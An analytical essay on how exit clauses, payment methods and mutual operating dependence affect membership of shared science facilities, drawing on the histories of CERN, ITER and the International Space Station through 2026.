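On 7 May 2009, a few months before the Large Hadron Collider was due to start experiments, Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed that Austria leave CERN. Austria paid about €16 million a year, which was roughly 2 percent of CERN's budget but 70 percent of what Austria spent on international cooperation in the natural sciences. Hahn wanted to spend the money on research grants and several smaller international projects, according to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009).

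Physicists protested Austria's planned withdrawal from CERN, and more than 20,000 people signed a petition within a week. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, announced that ministers from his party would not support the withdrawal. It needed unanimous cabinet approval, so his announcement ended the plan. Austria would have been the third country to leave CERN (Banks, 2009, *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*).

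Besides the petition, the cost of leaving may have influenced Faymann's decision. A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Vienna (2009) attributes the decision partly to the government realising late what withdrawal would cost. Critics put the bill at about €100 million, or about six years of contributions, mainly for Austria's share of the new collider and for the pensions and health insurance of Austrian staff. The figure is second-hand and comes from people who opposed leaving, and the convention does not mention such a charge. But if even half of it was right, leaving CERN was much more expensive than the convention's exit clause suggests.

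Austria stayed because one party in a coalition could block the decision to leave. If the same minister had served in a single-party government, Austria might well have left at the end of 2010.

### Can a strict exit clause bind a later government?

The argument for strict exit terms needs five premises:

1. At some point, a government that did not negotiate the treaty will want to leave.
2. The terms make leaving slow or expensive enough that this government would rather stay.
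3. If it leaves anyway, it will honour the terms, including bills that fall due afterwards.
4. It cannot get most of the benefits of leaving while remaining a member.
5. Governments will sign a treaty with such terms in the first place.

CERN's history suggests that governments can lose interest in a laboratory for reasons unrelated to its quality. Austria's minister wanted the country to leave CERN just as the collider was about to start, which CERN's director-general called possibly the best time ever to be a member.

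A waiting period only delays a government's departure, and Yugoslavia left as soon as its wait was over. A politician who wants to cut spending before the next election may gain little from a departure that takes two years, but a committed opponent of membership can give notice early in the term. A debt is a more effective deterrent because it reduces the savings from leaving. The reported €100 million bill in Austria suggests that ministers notice such costs, though perhaps only after announcing a decision.

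The other members also need a way to collect what a departing member owes. CERN's convention sends disputes between members to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. ITER's members must first try consultation and mediation, and a dispute then goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. ITER has the strictest exit terms of the three, but no court could enforce them against an unwilling state. A country that left without finishing its components would damage its reputation and might have trouble joining the next project, but that may not deter a government that has already decided to leave.

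The fourth premise is the weakest, because a government can often stop contributing without leaving. The United States cut its ITER funding in 2008, during the ten years in which it had no right to withdraw. CERN can suspend the vote of a state in arrears or expel it, but neither is much of a threat to a government that wants to leave. An exit clause would need to be paired with penalties for non-payment, and even these would work only on a member that valued what it would lose.

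#### The risk that strict terms deter members

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares exit clauses to insurance. Governments do not know how a treaty will turn out, so they commit more readily, and to more demanding terms, if they can leave when it goes badly. The right to leave also gives a member a way to demand changes, as Britain did at CERN. If Britain could not have left, the other members would have had less reason to change the formula, and Britain might have expressed its resentment in some other way.

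In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty collection to argue that governments fit a treaty's terms to the problem they are trying to solve, and that they want more flexibility when they are less certain about the future. On this view, a treaty should make leaving hard if the main danger is that a partner will break its promise, and easy if the main danger is that the project will turn out to be a mistake, but large science projects face both dangers.

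Governments will sometimes accept strict terms. ITER's seven parties, including the United States, agreed to a ten-year bar on leaving. The United States had left the design phase in 1998, which may have made the others keener on the bar. In return for accepting it, each member can veto a change to the cost shares or the total budget for a phase. At CERN a majority can outvote a member on the budget, and leaving is easier. International organisations are more likely to have exit clauses when a majority can outvote a member than when decisions must be unanimous. Governments would take on more risk by joining a shared facility that combined majority voting with a ten-year bar than they do at CERN or ITER.

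These cases suggest that strict exit terms are better at protecting the members who stay than at keeping a government that wants to leave. Even if ITER's construction debt didn't stop a member from leaving, it would give the others a claim to the missing components or money. Facilities can also keep their members without strict terms. The ISS has the easiest exit of the three and has not lost a partner, despite Russia's repeated talk of leaving.

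### What usually happens when states withdraw

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have collected the most complete data on withdrawals from international organisations. Their policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 488 withdrawals since 1914 and finds that they are usually strategic and costly, and often temporary. States frequently leave, or threaten to leave, because they want the organisation to change. Their *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) describes exit as a form of costly negotiation.

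CERN fits this pattern only in part. Britain was clearly bargaining, and Spain later rejoined. But Yugoslavia seems to have run out of money, and Austria's minister wanted to spend his budget on something else. Better terms might have satisfied either country, but there is no sign that either was trying to reform CERN.

In earlier statistical work on 493 organisations since 1945, the two researchers found that geopolitics explained about 200 withdrawals better than domestic politics or features of the organisations did. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when an important member had already left. They found that nationalist governments were not the main driver, although later research by others disputes this.

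Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that a member's departure does not generally cause an organisation to end. It can hasten the end if the member is a founder, but if the member is economically powerful, its departure seems to help the organisation survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns. These findings make it hard to predict what would happen if the United States left the ISS or ITER, because it is both a founder and the largest economy in each.

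A more basic problem with applying these averages is that most international organisations consist of offices, meetings and rules, so they can lose a rich member, cut their staff and carry on until it returns. A reactor cannot go as long without a missing component, nor a space station without its main source of money, so the finding that organisations usually survive may be too optimistic for shared facilities.

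### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. They include the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The State Department called the organisations redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests, according to the American Society of International Law.

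The list does not include the ISS, ITER or CERN, though the United States has no CERN membership to give up. None of the 66 entries is a jointly owned facility of comparable size. The closest by name is probably the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories, which is an association of laboratories rather than a jointly owned laboratory.

The absence of the ISS and ITER from the list is only weak evidence that joint ownership protected them, though ITER's inclusion would have been strong evidence that it didn't. The review behind the list was supposed to cover every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged and every treaty to which it was a party, so it should have included both. But they differ from the 66 listed bodies in many ways besides ownership. Leaving the ISS would have meant giving up an American laboratory with American astronauts on board,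 while leaving the cotton committee meant giving up some meetings and statistics. Many of the listed bodies also work on climate, migration or development, where the administration disagreed with their aims, and it had no such disagreement with spaceflight or fusion.

The memorandum better shows how little an exit clause can do. For the UN bodies, it defines withdrawal as ceasing to participate or to pay, as far as the law permits. Many of these bodies are parts of the UN that a country cannot formally leave while it remains in the UN, but the administration did not treat that as an obstacle. In September 2026 the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, despite having been a member since 2000. *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away from* (Lee, 2026) reported that only Russia and Belarus had left before.

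The president's memorandum also left the review open, so more withdrawals may follow. The United States has had the right to give notice of withdrawal from ITER since 2017, and it can leave the space station at any time with a year's notice.

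## Paying in hardware and surviving yearly budgets

A government can stop paying for a project by leaving it out of the next budget, whereas leaving the treaty requires it to give notice, wait and perhaps settle its debts. Most legislatures vote on spending every year, so a project that takes 20 years to build needs about 20 favourable votes in each member country, while its opponents need to win only once. If a project had a 95 percent chance of surviving each vote, and the votes were independent, its chance of surviving all 20 would be about 36 percent.

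No partner has given notice of withdrawal under the Space Station Agreement, but members of the US Congress have often tried to end the station. In *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress, Smith (2002) counts 22 attempts between 1991 and 2000 to do so through NASA's funding bills, and three more through other legislation. All 25 failed, one by a single vote.

A facility can survive losing a budget vote, because the legislature can restore the money a year later, as Congress did for ITER in 2009. But by then contractors may have laid off engineers, and the other members will have learned not to rely on that country's promises. Some facilities are more exposed to budget cuts than others, partly because they collect their members' money in different ways.

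### Three ways to pay

CERN's members pay in cash. Under Article VII of its convention, the council sets each state's share according to its average national income over the latest three years with available statistics. The council can cap the percentage that any one state pays, and it can reduce a state's contribution in special circumstances, such as low income per head, as it did for Spain in the 1960s. A formula leaves members little to haggle over from year to year, and CERN can spend the money wherever it gets the best equipment. To a finance ministry, however, the contribution is a large payment to a laboratory abroad, which is how Austria's science minister saw it in 2009.

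Europe pays five elevenths of ITER's construction costs and the other six members pay one eleventh each, regardless of income, so India owes as much as the United States. The members provide most of this in kind. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the negotiators divided the reactor's components into about 90 packages and allocated them among the members. Each member's domestic agency hires manufacturers, usually at home, and delivers the finished parts to France.

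ITER credits each delivery at a value the members agreed in advance, in a unit worth $1,000 in January 1989. If a component costs twice as much as planned, the member making it pays the difference and gets no extra credit. The share of contributions made in kind therefore depends on how it is counted. ITER puts it at nine-tenths, while the Commission expected "more than 80%". In 2023 the ITER Organization received €541 million in cash and recorded €82 million in kind. A single year may not be typical, because ITER gives credit only when a manufacturer reaches a milestone, but the figures show that a project paid for in hardware still needs a lot of cash for staff, assembly and licensing.

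Each space station partner pays for its own parts and a fair share of the common running costs. These terms are in Article 15 of the Space Station Agreement, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, as *Article 15 Funding*. A partner's financial obligations are subject to "the availability of appropriated funds", and it promises only its "best efforts" to obtain the money. If it runs short, it must notify and consult the others. The partners also agree to minimize payments to each other, using barter if necessary. For example, Europe supplied NASA with a connecting module in return for the launch of its laboratory.

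Russia was the main exception. NASA had paid it about $800 million for station cooperation by 2002, Smith reports. But for station operations, the two countries agreed to exchange services rather than money, according to GAO.

| | CERN | ITER (construction) | ISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets a member's share | National income | Fixed fractions | The parts it agreed to supply, plus a share of common running costs |
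| Form of payment | Cash | Mostly hardware, some cash | Its own hardware and services, and barter |
| Where most of the money goes | Wherever CERN buys | The member's own manufacturers | The partner's own space industry |
| Who pays if a part costs more than planned | All the members, through CERN's budget | The member making it | The partner that owns it |

In 2001, the United States showed how weak the promise in Article 15 is. Facing almost $5 billion in new cost growth, the Bush administration decided to stop building at a stage it called "core complete". It cancelled or deferred an American living module and an American lifeboat. Without them, the station could have supported a crew of only three instead of seven. Europe, Canada and Japan had already spent about $8.2 billion of the roughly $11 billion they planned to spend on the station, and a smaller crew meant much less research in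 their laboratories. They protested, but the Agreement entitled them to little more than consultations. The crew eventually grew to seven.

### Why hardware might protect a project

Besides giving each member's companies experience for later fusion plants, contributions in kind may have a political advantage, which works in four steps:

1. A member's contribution becomes a set of contracts for its own companies and laboratories.
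2. The regions where these are located gain jobs and income.
3. Companies, laboratories and regional politicians lobby to keep the contracts.
4. Legislators vote to fund the project, including some who care little about the science.

Governments behave as though the contracts matter. A 2005 American law allowed the United States to join ITER only if it manufactured a share of the high-technology components at least as large as its share of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service. When Japan lost the contest to host the reactor, its compensation included the right to supply components worth about 10 percent of construction costs that Europe had agreed to provide.

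It's less clear that domestic contracts can save a project from cancellation. Almost all national projects spend their money at home, yet legislatures cancel plenty of them. Contributions in kind address the objection that the money is going abroad, but not the objection that the government should spend it on something else at home.

### The space station's one-vote escape

By June 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion since 1985 for the space station, which was then called Freedom and did not yet involve Russia, but NASA had launched none of it. On 23 June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against an amendment that would have removed nearly all the station's funding from a bill setting NASA's spending limits for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). A year earlier the station had won by 237 to 181. Lawmakers blamed the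 narrower margin on pressure to cut the deficit and the arrival of 114 new members.

The vote partly supports the political argument for home spending. Representatives from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the work was done, voted almost unanimously for the station. But those three states had only about 60 of the 435 seats, and support was weaker in other places with contracts. Two of the station's three main contractors were in southern California, and more than 4,000 Californians worked on the project, yet 18 of the state's 52 representatives voted to cancel it. One of them, Anthony Beilenson, said that many station workers lived in his district but that the project was not a wise use of taxes at the time.

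A few months later, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. That project also spent most of its money in the United States, and it had attracted little foreign funding.

The station, by contrast, had foreign partners. Europe, Japan and Canada had been part of the project since 1988 and had promised $8 billion in hardware, but they do not seem to have helped it much in the House. The supporters quoted by the Los Angeles Times talked about the aerospace industry, the American frontier and leadership in space, not about promises to allies. Other representatives may have mentioned those promises, since a newspaper can quote only a few speeches. But if the partners' investment had mattered much to the House, the vote should not have been so close.

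#### What Russia's entry changed

Russia joined the station too late to affect the one-vote result, though it is sometimes credited with rescuing the project. On 28 June, five days after that vote, the station won a House vote on its actual funding for the coming year by 220 to 196, according to *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, attributed the wider margin to heavy lobbying by the White House and the station's supporters in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs a Smaller Space Station*.

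The White House announced a preliminary agreement with Russia on 2 September. NASA said that Russian participation would save $2 billion, finish the station a year sooner and allow a crew of six instead of four. Later that month the Senate voted 59 to 40 against shutting down the station programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Bid to Halt U.S.-Russia Space Station* reported that Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa, a consistent opponent, changed sides because of Russia's involvement. He argued that the plan would help stabilise the Russian government, and that Russia would sell its hardware to other countries if the United States did not buy it.

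By June 1994 the station's majority in the House had grown from 24 votes to 123. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) names the agreement with Russia as a key factor, along with the redesign, the cost-cutting and an intense effort by the White House and NASA. All of these happened in the same year, so nobody can say how many votes the agreement added. Harkin's change of mind suggests that Russia's entry helped by giving legislators who cared about neither science nor aerospace jobs a foreign policy reason to support the station.

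That reason could also count against the station if relations with Russia worsened. In 1996 opponents argued that President Boris Yeltsin might lose the coming election to a Communist who would end the cooperation. NASA estimated that losing Russia would add $2 billion to the station's cost and 18 months to its schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs $1.8 Billion for Space Station*. NASA had once said that Russia's participation would save the same $2 billion.

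### The United States in ITER

The United States offers the best test of in-kind contributions at ITER because it supplies both hardware and cash and has treated the two differently.

The United States left ITER in 1998, during the design phase, over its management and predicted cost, according to AIP's *ITER Agreement Signed* (2006). Few American companies would have had much to lose at that stage. The remaining partners restructured the project, and in February 2003 the United States joined the negotiations to build it.

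The United States' return to ITER was still not secure. In 2005 Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, threatened to end American participation unless the government found an acceptable way to fund it. The concern was that ITER would take money from fusion research at home. The administration eased this concern by proposing a 10.9 percent increase in the fusion budget, and in September 2006 Boehlert said he was satisfied with the agreement. The United States signed it that November. The promise of ITER contracts had not been enough to reassure Congress, which also wanted more money for the domestic programme.

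At the time, the Department of Energy valued the American contribution at $1.122 billion, about 80 percent of it in kind. The estimate is now $6.5 billion, partly because of inflation. The United States has had to pay the rising cost of its own components, as intended under the treaty. The same arrangement protects it from overruns on other members' components, a protection Congress had also demanded in the 2005 law.

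#### Cuts and attempts to leave

Congress threatened the American contribution again after the 2008 cut. In the mid-2010s, after more delays, Senate appropriators tried three years in a row to end it. The House wanted to keep paying, and the final budgets preserved the contribution at a reduced level.

Lamar Alexander of Tennessee was one of the senators behind these attempts, even though Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American part of ITER, is in his state. By the political argument for hardware, he should have been one of the project's strongest defenders. But a senator could reasonably think Tennessee would do better if the money went to Oak Ridge's many other projects.

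The Trump administration made the latest attempts to cut the funding. For the 2026 fiscal year, it asked for $77.5 million, down from $200 million the year before. It also said it was reassessing ITER's place in American fusion strategy, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*. Congress provided $170.7 million. The administration asked for $77.5 million again for 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut and recommended slightly more than the 2026 amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

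The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 20 May 2026 by 34 votes to 25 (*Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee chairs the subcommittee that wrote it. When another Republican tried to cut the Department of Energy's science office to the level the president had requested, Fleischmann strongly opposed the amendment and the committee defeated it, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents public utilities. This fits the political argument better than Alexander's record does. But Fleischmann was defending the whole science budget, which supports laboratories across the country, so his opposition is weak evidence of a commitment to ITER in particular.

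#### Congress protected the hardware, not the cash

The best evidence for contributions in kind comes from the American budget for ITER. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget justification, *Fusion Energy Sciences*, separates money for American-made hardware from cash for the ITER Organization. In 2025 hardware received $144 million and the cash contribution was $56 million. In 2026 the United States budgeted $170.7 million for hardware and no cash contribution. The total fell by 15 percent, but hardware funding rose by 19 percent.

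This roughly fits the idea that money spent at home is easier to defend. If the United States had owed its whole contribution in cash, as a CERN member does, the cut might well have been deeper. But this is only one year, and the department could have put the hardware first for practical reasons, such as contracts it had already signed.

The protection also has limits. The 2027 request again included no cash, and it would have cut hardware funding by more than half. The administration wanted to spend more on American fusion companies and proposed an extra $35 million for partnerships with them. These companies also have employees and representatives in Congress. ITER took about 30 percent of the government's fusion research budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, so domestic rivals have a lot to gain from cuts to it.

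Withholding cash also causes problems, because ITER uses members' cash to pay its staff, obtain its nuclear licence and assemble the parts. The United States still plans to pay $703 million in cash after 2027, but ITER can't pay welders with that money until it arrives. If every member sent its hardware but withheld its cash, ITER would have all the components but couldn't pay anyone to assemble them.

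### What paying in hardware costs

ITER is far behind its original schedule, partly because of contributions in kind. The first plan was to finish construction in 2016, four years before the first experiments. A revision in 2016 moved the end of construction to 2025 and full operation to 2035. The current schedule, which ITER's director-general presented to the council in June 2024, has experiments starting in 2034 and full operation in 2039. Each revision added $5.2 billion to the cost.

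ITER's latest delay pushes the machine's first run back nine years, from 2025 to 2034, but full operation by only four. The 2016 plan began with a brief, low-energy test, followed by years of further assembly. The delay to full operation is shorter because the 2024 plan skips that test and begins with more useful experiments on a more complete reactor. ITER is still working to the 2024 dates.

#### How split manufacturing causes delay

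Article 7 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* makes the director-general responsible for the quality and fitness of the components, but the domestic agencies sign most of the contracts with the companies that make them. A manager on an ordinary construction site who receives a faulty part can withhold payment or hire another supplier, whereas ITER's director-general has to work through the agency of the member concerned. The council cannot move a component to a different member without the consent of those involved.

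Members also wanted experience with the most advanced technology, so the negotiators sometimes divided a single component among several of them. The reactor's vessel is a ring of nine steel sections, four from South Korea and five from Europe. Workers have to weld these together very precisely, but the edges of the first sections did not match the specified shape, and ITER had to stop and repair them. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistake, but splitting the work meant that two sets of factories had to learn to make a very difficult object, and neither was responsible for the finished ring.

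The space station had a similar problem with Zvezda, the Russian module that contained the crew's living quarters. Russia fell behind, and nobody else could supply a replacement quickly. NASA decided to build a temporary control module as insurance and took $200 million from other programmes to pay for it. By 2000, the estimated cost of building the American part of the station had risen from $17.4 billion to at least $24.1 billion. Smith names the delay to Zvezda as one factor. Another, unrelated to Russia, was an overrun of about $1 billion on Boeing's contract.

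#### How much of ITER's delay is due to the method

Some of ITER's problems would have happened no matter how its members paid. The pandemic closed factories. Engineers decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium, which is toxic and wears away more easily. That change accounts for about $1 billion of the latest $5.2 billion cost increase, according to the Congressional Research Service. ITER also had to strip and replace cooling pipes on its thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets, after some cracked. The cracking was a fault within one component rather than a mismatch between components from different countries.

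The Department of Energy blames the earlier delays partly on weak management and leadership at the ITER Organization. Better managers might have avoided some of these problems, and progress has been faster under recent managers. But any manager would struggle to run a project whose main suppliers answer to seven governments.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider is a rough comparison for ITER. CERN bought most of the accelerator with its members' cash and started it up in 2008, about three years late, while ITER's first experiments are 14 years late. Most of the difference is probably because ITER is harder to build. CERN had built several colliders before and already had the tunnel, but nobody had built a fusion reactor on ITER's scale. A reasonable guess is that contributions in kind have delayed ITER by several years, but account for less than half of the total delay.

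Delay can undo the political benefit of paying in hardware, because each extra year brings another budget vote. Suppose paying in hardware instead of cash raises a project's chance of surviving each annual vote from 95 to 97 percent. Over 20 years, its chance of surviving every vote rises from 36 to 54 percent. If paying in hardware also makes the project take five years longer, that chance falls to 47 percent, which is still better than with cash. If it adds 14 years, the chance falls to 36 percent, the same as with cash.

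## Why Russia stayed in the space station after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most of its cooperation with the West in space, but Russia stayed in the ISS. It could have left at any time with a year's notice, and its officials have often talked about leaving. Instead it has extended its commitment twice, first to 2028 and then to 2030.

The usual explanation is operating dependence, meaning that a facility cannot run safely unless particular members keep doing their part. Russian engines keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels power the Russian modules. But Russia also had no other space station to go to, and its space industry needed the work. It matters which explanation is right because designers of a shared facility can make its members depend on each other but cannot ensure that a member has nowhere else to go.

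### What each side supplies

The thin air at the station's altitude slows it, so it gradually sinks and needs regular pushes, called reboosts. Russia provides most of these with the engines of its Zvezda module and of Progress, its uncrewed cargo ship. The same engines move the station out of the way of debris. In return, the Russian segment relies on American solar arrays for electricity, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to Operate ISS Through 2028* (2023).

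The United States and Russia share the work of keeping the station pointed in the right direction, known as attitude control. American gyroscopes normally do this, and Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits or when a large disturbance, such as a docking, would overwhelm them.

Progress cargo spacecraft bring up the propellant the thrusters need. The one that docked in November 2026 carried 750 kg, according to TASS's *Progress cargo spacecraft carrying Teledroid robot docks with ISS*.

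| What the station needs | Main supplier | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Reboosts and avoiding debris | Russia | American cargo ships, in part |
| Attitude control | American gyroscopes and Russian thrusters | Neither system can do all of the other's work |
| Electricity | United States | Russia's own, much smaller solar arrays |
| Transport for crews | Russia's Soyuz and SpaceX's Crew Dragon | Each can stand in for the other |
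| A safe descent at the end | Russian Progress ships and an American deorbit vehicle | Nothing yet; the American vehicle is still in development |

The station depends much less on the other partners. Canada's robotic arm is important because it catches some of the cargo ships, but the station could fly without the European and Japanese laboratories. The mutual dependence in operating the ISS is therefore mainly between the United States and Russia, while the other three partners rely on both.

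#### Why an American and a Russian must be aboard

At least one American and one Russian must be on the station at all times to operate the two segments. This would be hard to guarantee if each country flew only its own people. A long grounding of Soyuz would eventually leave the station without a Russian, and a Crew Dragon that had to leave in an emergency would take every American with it.

Under a 2022 agreement, NASA and Roscosmos put at least one American on each Soyuz and one Russian on each Crew Dragon, without payment. The purpose is to keep the station running if either vehicle is out of service for a long time, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024).

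The precaution soon looked sensible, because in November 2025 a service platform collapsed at the Soyuz launch pad in Baikonur and delayed a series of Russian flights. The next Russian to reach the station, Andrey Fedyaev, arrived on a Crew Dragon in February 2026.

### Exchanged hostages

Rulers once sealed treaties by exchanging relatives as hostages, so that whoever broke the peace would lose a son or daughter. The economist Oliver Williamson applied this idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a manufacturer builds a factory that is useful only for supplying one customer. Once it is built, the customer can demand a lower price because the manufacturer has no one else to sell to. A sensible manufacturer will anticipate this and may refuse to build the factory.

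Williamson's solution is for the customer to also make an investment that loses its value if the deal ends, which serves as a "hostage". One of his examples was oil companies that supplied each other in different regions, so a company that cut off its rival would put its own supplies at risk. Neither company has to trust the other, because a company that would gain G by breaking the deal and lose a hostage worth H will keep the deal as long as H is greater than G.

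In this theory, a good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it but not to the side that holds it, because the holder may be tempted to keep something it values. Williamson gave the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and should send the less beautiful one.

The ISS fits this theory well. Russia's modules would lose most of their electricity without the American arrays, and the American modules would eventually fall out of orbit without Russian propulsion. Each country has spent a lot on hardware that is worth little without the other's, and neither can easily take over the other's share. Gateway had no comparable mutual dependence, because its modules were still on the ground and NASA's plans did not depend on them.

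Transport to the station shows what can happen when only one partner depends on the other. Between the space shuttle's retirement in 2011 and Crew Dragon's first flights in 2020, NASA's astronauts could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz. Russia charged "higher and higher prices" for seats, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Lack of Redundancy for ISS Operations* (2024). Once both countries had a working spacecraft, they could trade seats for free.

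### From threats to the 2030 agreement

Dmitry Rogozin, a provocative nationalist politician, headed Roscosmos when Russia invaded Ukraine. On the day of the invasion, after the United States announced new sanctions, he asked on Twitter who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if the West blocked cooperation. In later tweets he implied that Russia might withdraw.

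Russia did not act on any of this. In July 2022 Yuri Borisov replaced Rogozin, and the two agencies agreed to exchange crew seats. Later that month Borisov announced that Russia would leave the station "after 2024", which many people took to mean as soon as 2024 ended. He soon said the departure could come later. SpaceNews reported that Sergei Krikalev, who ran Roscosmos's human spaceflight programmes, said the phrase "could mean 2025, 2028 or 2030". *Will Russia Withdraw From the Space Station?* (Abbey, 2022) says that Russia was by then reportedly saying it would not leave until it had built its own station, some time after 2028.

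Borisov doubted that Russia would stay until 2030. He said Russia had too little research to do on the station, and he worried about the condition of the older modules, which were designed to last 15 years. In April 2023, after Russian engineers had reviewed the hardware, the government committed to staying until 2028. The other partners had already agreed to 2030.

The 2028 date lasted for three years. In mid-2025 the new head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, held talks in Houston and met NASA's acting administrator in Florida. That August he still said the two countries would operate the station until 2028 and then begin bringing it down, according to The Moscow Times.

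By April 2026 Bakanov was discussing operations through 2030 with the Americans. In June a dispute over an air leak led NASA to order five of the seven crew members into a docked Crew Dragon. In July NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, travelled to Baikonur for a Soyuz launch, and Bakanov agreed to operate the station through 2030 and keep exchanging seats. The two countries also agreed on a joint programme for winding down flights in late 2030.

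The date may move again, to 2032. In late October, First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov told Russia's upper house of parliament that Russia was discussing that extension with its partners, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *International Space Station operations may be extended until 2032*.

### Five explanations for staying

All five common explanations predict that Russia would stay in 2022, so the fact that it stayed gives little reason to prefer one over another. Their predictions differ more about when Russia would want to leave and which other projects would survive.

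| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Neither side leaves while the segments need each other, whatever its officials say. Cooperation ends in projects where each side can replace the other. |
| No other station | Russia's departure date follows the schedule of its own station, and Russia leaves once that station works. |
| Prestige and jobs | Russia stays while the ISS supports its space industry, and loses interest if another project offers as much. |
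| Working ties between engineers | Technical cooperation stays smooth through political crises. The partnership suffers if the engineers stop trusting each other. |
| Danger of an uncontrolled re-entry | Neither side leaves before there is a safe way to bring the station down. After that, either might. |

#### Mutual dependence

The best evidence that mutual dependence kept Russia in the station is that other joint space projects broke down after the invasion. Europe withdrew from its close cooperation with Russia on science missions and rockets. Northrop Grumman lost its supply of Russian and Ukrainian hardware for Antares, an American cargo rocket, and bought launches from SpaceX while it waited for a new version. These breaks caused delays and expense, but the companies and agencies could carry on. Separating the American and Russian segments of the ISS, however, would have been extremely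 difficult, if not impossible.

Mutual dependence also explains why the United States kept working with Russia. Bill Nelson, who then ran NASA, told Congress in April 2023, "We built it together and we have to operate it together." He also said NASA needed its waiver from a sanctions law extended so that it could keep providing money to Russia.

Mutual dependence explains Russia's choice of dates less well. The segments will depend on each other as much in 2029 as in 2027, so dependence alone gave Russia no reason to commit only to 2028 while everyone else committed to 2030. Russia may have held back to improve its bargaining position, knowing that NASA needed its engines until the end, but its plans for its own station are a simpler explanation.

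#### No other station

In July 2022 Russia was reportedly unwilling to leave the ISS until it had its own station. In 2023 it committed to the ISS until 2028, the year the first module of the planned Russian Orbital Station is now due to launch. TASS reported in May 2026 that Bakanov had stressed the importance of timing the end of the ISS to match the new station's deployment.

Russia's lack of an alternative explains the latest extensions less well, because they run past the planned start of its new station. Russia has agreed to stay until 2030 and is discussing 2032, but according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026), Manturov said this did not change the plan to start deploying the new station in 2028. However, the station would not be complete when its first module launched, and Russian officials may privately expect delays. Russia's space programme has had years of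 budget shortages, so a cautious planner would want to keep the ISS for a while after the new station was due.

The United States is in a similar position. In October 2026 NASA was still inviting proposals for the commercial stations meant to follow the ISS, and it expects to award contracts in spring 2027. Even on an earlier timetable, GAO thought the first of these stations was more likely to be ready in 2031 than in 2030.

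#### Prestige and jobs

RSC Energia, a state company, builds the Soyuz and Progress spacecraft and runs the Russian segment of the ISS, so it has an interest in the station continuing. The station is also one of the few places where Russia still works as a near-equal of the United States. Nelson liked to compare it to the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission, when American and Soviet crews met in orbit during the Cold War. These are good reasons for Russian officials to want a space station, but weaker reasons to stay in the ISS, because Energia could also work on a Russian station, which might bring more prestige.

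Russia does not seem to have stayed mainly for NASA's money. It lost most of its income from selling Soyuz seats once Crew Dragon was flying, yet in 2022 it still agreed to swap seats with NASA without payment. Jobs may matter more, though indirectly. If the government could not afford to keep the space industry busy with a new station, the ISS would be the only reliable source of work.

#### Working ties between engineers

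NASA and Roscosmos have worked together on the ISS for decades, and their engineers often cooperate well. In December 2022 a docked Soyuz lost its coolant and became unsafe for the three people who were due to return in it, two Russians and the American Frank Rubio. The agencies had no plan for this. After consulting SpaceX, they agreed that Russia would send an empty Soyuz as a replacement, and Rubio's planned six-month stay became 371 days.

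The NASA Office of Inspector General described the coordination as consistent and effective, although the war was ten months old. The agencies coordinated without being sure what had gone wrong. Russia first blamed a tiny meteoroid, but Nelson said in 2023 that NASA had more or less ruled that out. The Inspector General later called a strike by a meteoroid or debris the probable cause.

The June 2026 dispute is good evidence that such ties were not the main reason Russia stayed. NASA trusted Roscosmos's plans so little that it prepared for an evacuation, yet Russia agreed to a longer partnership less than six weeks later. Good relations between engineers probably make the station easier to keep running, but the governments seem willing to continue without them.

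#### Danger of an uncontrolled re-entry

The station weighs about 420 tonnes. If it fell to Earth uncontrolled, large pieces could hit a populated area, and neither Russia nor the United States would want the blame. This gives both countries a strong reason not to leave suddenly.

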